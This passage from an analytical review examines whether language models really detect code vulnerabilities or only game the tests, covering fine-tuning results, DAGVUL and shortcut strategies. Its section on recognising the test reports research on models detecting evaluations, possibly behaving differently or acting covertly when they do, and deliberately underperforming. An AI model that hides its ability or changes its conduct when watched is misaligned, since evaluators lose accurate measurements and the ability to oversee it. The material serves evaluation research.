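- It can tell vulnerable code from unrelated code but not from its own fix.
- Its success depends on how much text the fix changed.
- Its score falls when someone edits the code without changing its meaning.

The first symptom was very clear. This table gives averages over the five models, calculated from the published results:

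| Safe code in training | Written reasoning | Safe code in the test | Vulnerable code flagged | Safe code flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | No | Unrelated | 83.4% | 24.7% | 58.7 points |
| Unrelated | Yes | Unrelated | 58.2% | 25.6% | 32.6 points |
| Unrelated | No | Fixed versions | 97.3% | 94.6% | 2.7 points |
| Unrelated | Yes | Fixed versions | 60.4% | 55.8% | 4.5 points |
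| Fixed versions | No | Fixed versions | 70.5% | 61.0% | 9.5 points |
| Fixed versions | Yes | Fixed versions | 52.4% | 46.9% | 5.5 points |

Models that had trained on unrelated code without reasoning flagged 94% to 95% of the fixed functions. Huang and colleagues conclude that written reasoning greatly reduces these false alarms. It did reduce them, but the share of vulnerable functions that the models found fell almost as much, which suggests that reasoning mainly made the models flag less code. The difference between the shares of vulnerable and fixed functions flagged, which corresponds to the net score, rose by only about two points. For models that had trained on fixed versions, reasoning made this difference smaller.

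The 94% to 95% figure may also be inflated. The same models flagged 83% of the vulnerable functions in one test and 97% in the other, so the two test sets evidently contained different functions, although both were drawn from the same 24,747. Some of the vulnerable functions in the test against fixes would then have been in the models' training data. A model that has memorized a function as vulnerable is likely to flag a nearly identical fixed version too.

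The second symptom, worse performance on more similar pairs, was weak. Huang and colleagues measured the similarity of each pair with CodeBLEU, which compares the text, structure and data flow of two pieces of code. Without reasoning, all five models did slightly worse on more similar pairs, but the correlations were only between −0.03 and −0.07, so similarity accounted for at most about half a percent of the variation. The effect looks larger in the averages, where Qwen3-8B's F1 rose from 50 on the most similar pairs to 63 on the least similar.

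Huang and colleagues acknowledge that small changes are harder for anyone to judge, including human experts. They found no reliable link for the models that wrote out their reasoning, but those models scored so poorly on every group of pairs that the low scores could have hidden a weak link.

To test for the third symptom, Huang and colleagues made seven kinds of edit that preserve the code's meaning. Models without reasoning lost between 3.86 and 7.21 points of F1, while those with reasoning mostly lost about one point or less, and a few improved. But the models with reasoning also missed more bugs. On patched pairs, for example, DeepSeek LLM 7B found 73% of the vulnerable functions without reasoning and 46% with it. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model tends to call code safe when it can't complete an argument for a flaw. That would make its verdicts steadier without making it better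 at recognising a fix.

One of the models, Qwen3-8B, could already write out its reasoning before fine-tuning, so its results show more clearly what the training added. Its ability to tell vulnerable code from unrelated code, measured by the same difference, rose from 7 to 34 points. Its ability to tell vulnerable code from the fixed version rose from 3 to 6 points when fixed versions were included in training.

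The five models had learned to write reasoning that looked like an analysis, but it still contained basic mistakes and was often wrong. Huang and colleagues had another model sort the errors, and found that false alarms often came from misreading control flow or inventing the behaviour of library functions. Missed vulnerabilities more often involved the wrong class of weakness or a misunderstanding of concurrent operations.

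### Learning how to answer

Fine-tuning can change a model's usual answer without making it better at recognising vulnerabilities. Zibaeirad and Vieira fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on several datasets and tested the results on Linux kernel code. After training on the VDISC dataset, the model flagged 90% of the vulnerable code from before 2025 and cleared 7% of the fixed code. After training on PrimeVul, it flagged 1% of the vulnerable code and cleared 98% of the fixed code. Neither version could tell vulnerable code from its fix.

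Another model, Qwen3-4B, appeared to improve with fine-tuning from 12% accuracy to between 40% and 50%, though guessing would have scored 50%. The original model had given a verdict on only about a third of the samples, and the scoring counted the rest as wrong, so fine-tuning had mostly taught it to give a verdict.

The security-tuned models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested also showed no gain on patched pairs, and three of the seven scored below zero. One of them, VulnLLM-R-7B, answered in the format from its training instead of the requested one for 27% of the functions, which lowered its score. When another model extracted its verdicts, its pair-correct score rose from 7% to 12%.

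Despite these results, training may sometimes help. The ordinary version of Qwen3-8B, which was trained to follow instructions, had a net score of 12 points on the same pairs, compared with −2 for the version without that training.

### DAGVUL and Claude Sonnet 4.5

Lu and colleagues provide the best evidence that specialised training can improve vulnerability reasoning. Their system, DAGVUL, trains a model to write its reasoning as a *directed acyclic graph*, a set of steps linked in one direction with no loops. The model first states facts from the code, such as the size of a buffer. It then draws conclusions and must name the steps each one depends on. It ends by stating either that a flaw is real or that the code prevents it.

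Lu and colleagues first trained two models with 8 billion parameters on 8,157 example graphs written by DeepSeek-R1. They then used *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good outputs. The reward had two parts:

reward = weight₁ × structure + weight₂ × conclusion

The structure part was a rule-based check that every line of reasoning led to a final conclusion. For the other part, DeepSeek-R1 judged whether that conclusion matched the known answer.

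They tested the models on 114 functions from SVEN, a public set of real vulnerabilities, after removing 303 samples that came from the same commits as the training data. As in their other experiments, a model got credit for a vulnerable function only if it named the right root cause. The Llama-based version scored 78.90, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, scored 76.11.

That comparison depends heavily on the prompt. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages for 57 vulnerable and 57 safe functions. Each Sonnet row shows the model's best result with that kind of prompt.

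| Model | Prompt names the bug class | Right cause named | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGVUL (Llama) | Yes | 43 | 9 | 78.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 43 | 13 | 76.11 |
| DAGVUL (Llama) | No | 29 | 9 | 61.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 44 | 17 | 74.58 |

When the prompt named the bug class, Sonnet and DAGVUL effectively tied. They explained the same number of vulnerabilities correctly, and their scores differed only because of four false alarms. Without the hint, Sonnet correctly explained 15 more vulnerabilities than DAGVUL. The other DAGVUL model, based on Qwen3-8B, did better than the first with a score of 70.97, but was still below Sonnet.

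Matching Sonnet in one setting is impressive for a model of this size, and there are good reasons to think that DAGVUL's reasoning improved. With the basic prompt, Qwen3-8B trained on ordinary written reasoning named the right cause for 49 vulnerable functions but raised 46 false alarms. The DAGVUL version named the right cause for 33 and raised only three false alarms. A model that had only become more reluctant to flag code would have lost correct reports and false alarms at about the same rate. Applying the same kind of reinforcement learning to ordinary reasoning also gave a lower F1 than DAGVUL, at 58.06.

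DAGVUL may instead have learned to write the kind of explanation that earns credit. Lu and colleagues built the reference answers for SVEN the same way as those used in training, and the training data covered all nine weakness classes in the test, so the models had practised writing conclusions that match such references. A model that knows the usual causes of these nine kinds of bug also has much less to work out once the prompt names one of them, which would fit the Llama version's sharp drop without that hint.

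The structure of the reasoning doesn't show whether the model reasoned or matched patterns. Even after training, only 68% of the Llama version's graphs were complete, and the scoring accepted incomplete graphs if they had a readable conclusion. Removing the reward for structure lowered the F1 from 78.90 to 72.90, so the structure did help. It may have helped the model connect facts to its verdict, or only made its conclusions more consistent with the examples.

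Existing tests could help separate the two readings. If the improvement is real, DAGVUL should keep its advantage on weakness classes missing from its training data and on the edited Juliet programs that Lu and colleagues gave to other models. If its verdicts depend on the graph, they should also change when someone alters an important step, as in the experiments by Lanham and colleagues. If DAGVUL mainly learned the form, its advantage should shrink in both cases, and altering the graph should often leave its verdict unchanged. Lu and colleagues don't report results for DAGVUL on any of these tests.

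Two agents that could search the repository, Claude Code and Codex, scored 78.48 and 81.40 on the basic version of the task without DAGVUL's training. A good score evidently doesn't require the graph format, although the agents' extra context makes the comparison uneven.

### Recognising the test

Lu and colleagues found explicit mentions of their inserted changes in Claude Sonnet 4's explanations. The model's score on the Juliet programs rose after the edits when the prompt named the bug class. Lu and colleagues suggest that its training may have included defences against such edits.

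Sonnet 4 correctly explained 79% of the vulnerable programs after the edits, up from 52%, but it was also flagging nearly every program as vulnerable. The published percentages imply that its false alarms rose from 25 to 49, with only about 50 safe programs in the set. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that it analysed the edited programs better. Detecting the edits may have made it more likely to flag any program, though the experiment can't establish that cause.

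More generally, models can often tell a test from real use when someone asks them to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Its measure was AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the commercial models, the newest from each company did best.

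These figures measure how well models can recognize a test when asked, not how often they do so unprompted. The researchers selected the questions that worked best for each model, and asking whether something is a test may itself suggest the idea to the model. Examining a model's internals avoids the need to ask. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. As with the probes for vulnerable code, this doesn't show that the models use the information.

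The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that such changes had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. Both results could be right, because a model may notice a test without acting on it. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently.

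*A Calibrated Instrument* describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

It is unclear how much evaluation awareness affects vulnerability tests. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a finding that models are more sensitive to safety evaluations than to tests of ability, and most vulnerability tests measure ability. However, *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists remembering a well-known benchmark among the ways a model can identify a test, and Juliet and the OWASP Benchmark are public and well known. A model that recognised one of them might expect a planted flaw and flag the code more readily than it would in a real project, even if it had never seen the answers. A model could also deliberately do badly, and the test would then understate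 its ability.

### The cost of passing each test

The table below ranks the tests, starting with the easiest to pass without understanding. "Measurement" means researchers have published results showing the effect, and "argument" means the effect follows from arithmetic or seems plausible but hasn't been demonstrated. The order is partly a judgement, especially in the lower half.

| Test | What passing without understanding would take | Basis |
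|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerable functions, with no safe ones included | Flagging everything | Argument: this scores 100% by definition |
| Keeping the same verdict after meaning-preserving edits | Flagging everything, or training on similar edits | Measurement: CodeLlama 34B lost no correct answers over 84 edited samples, and Risse and Böhme's models recovered about two-thirds of their losses |
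| F1 on functions from mixed sources | Counting words or simple features of the code | Measurement: such counts came close to the best models on Big-Vul and Devign and matched them on PrimeVul |
| Choosing the vulnerable function when a pair appears together | Choosing the shorter function | Measurement: right in 87.5% of pairs |
| Pair-correct, with each function shown separately | Guessing, for a score of up to 25% | Argument: follows from the null model |
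| Multiple-choice questions about data flow | Assuming that everything is connected | Measurement: three models did this in SV-TrustEval-C, but it failed when the elements were unconnected |
| Resisting false notes about the code | Giving the same verdict whatever the notes say | Argument: Kimi K2.6's high flag rate makes this plausible |
| Net score on patched pairs | Recognising the kind of code that fixes add | Argument: probes found such a signal, but nobody has shown that it produces the verdicts |
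| Naming the root cause | Remembering the published explanation, or reciting the usual cause for that kind of bug | Argument: DAGVUL's results fit both this and real improvement |
| Showing hypotheses and tests in a transcript | Taking steps that look like tests but can't change the verdict | Measurement that such steps occur; argument that they could account for a good result |
| Reporting only bugs that crash the program | Making many guesses and discarding those that fail | Measurement for fuzzers; argument for language models |
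| Predicting exact values partway through a program | Having seen the program and its values in training | Argument |
| Writing a long machine-checked proof | Searching until the checker accepts every step | Argument: blind search is unlikely to produce proofs as long as Claude's |
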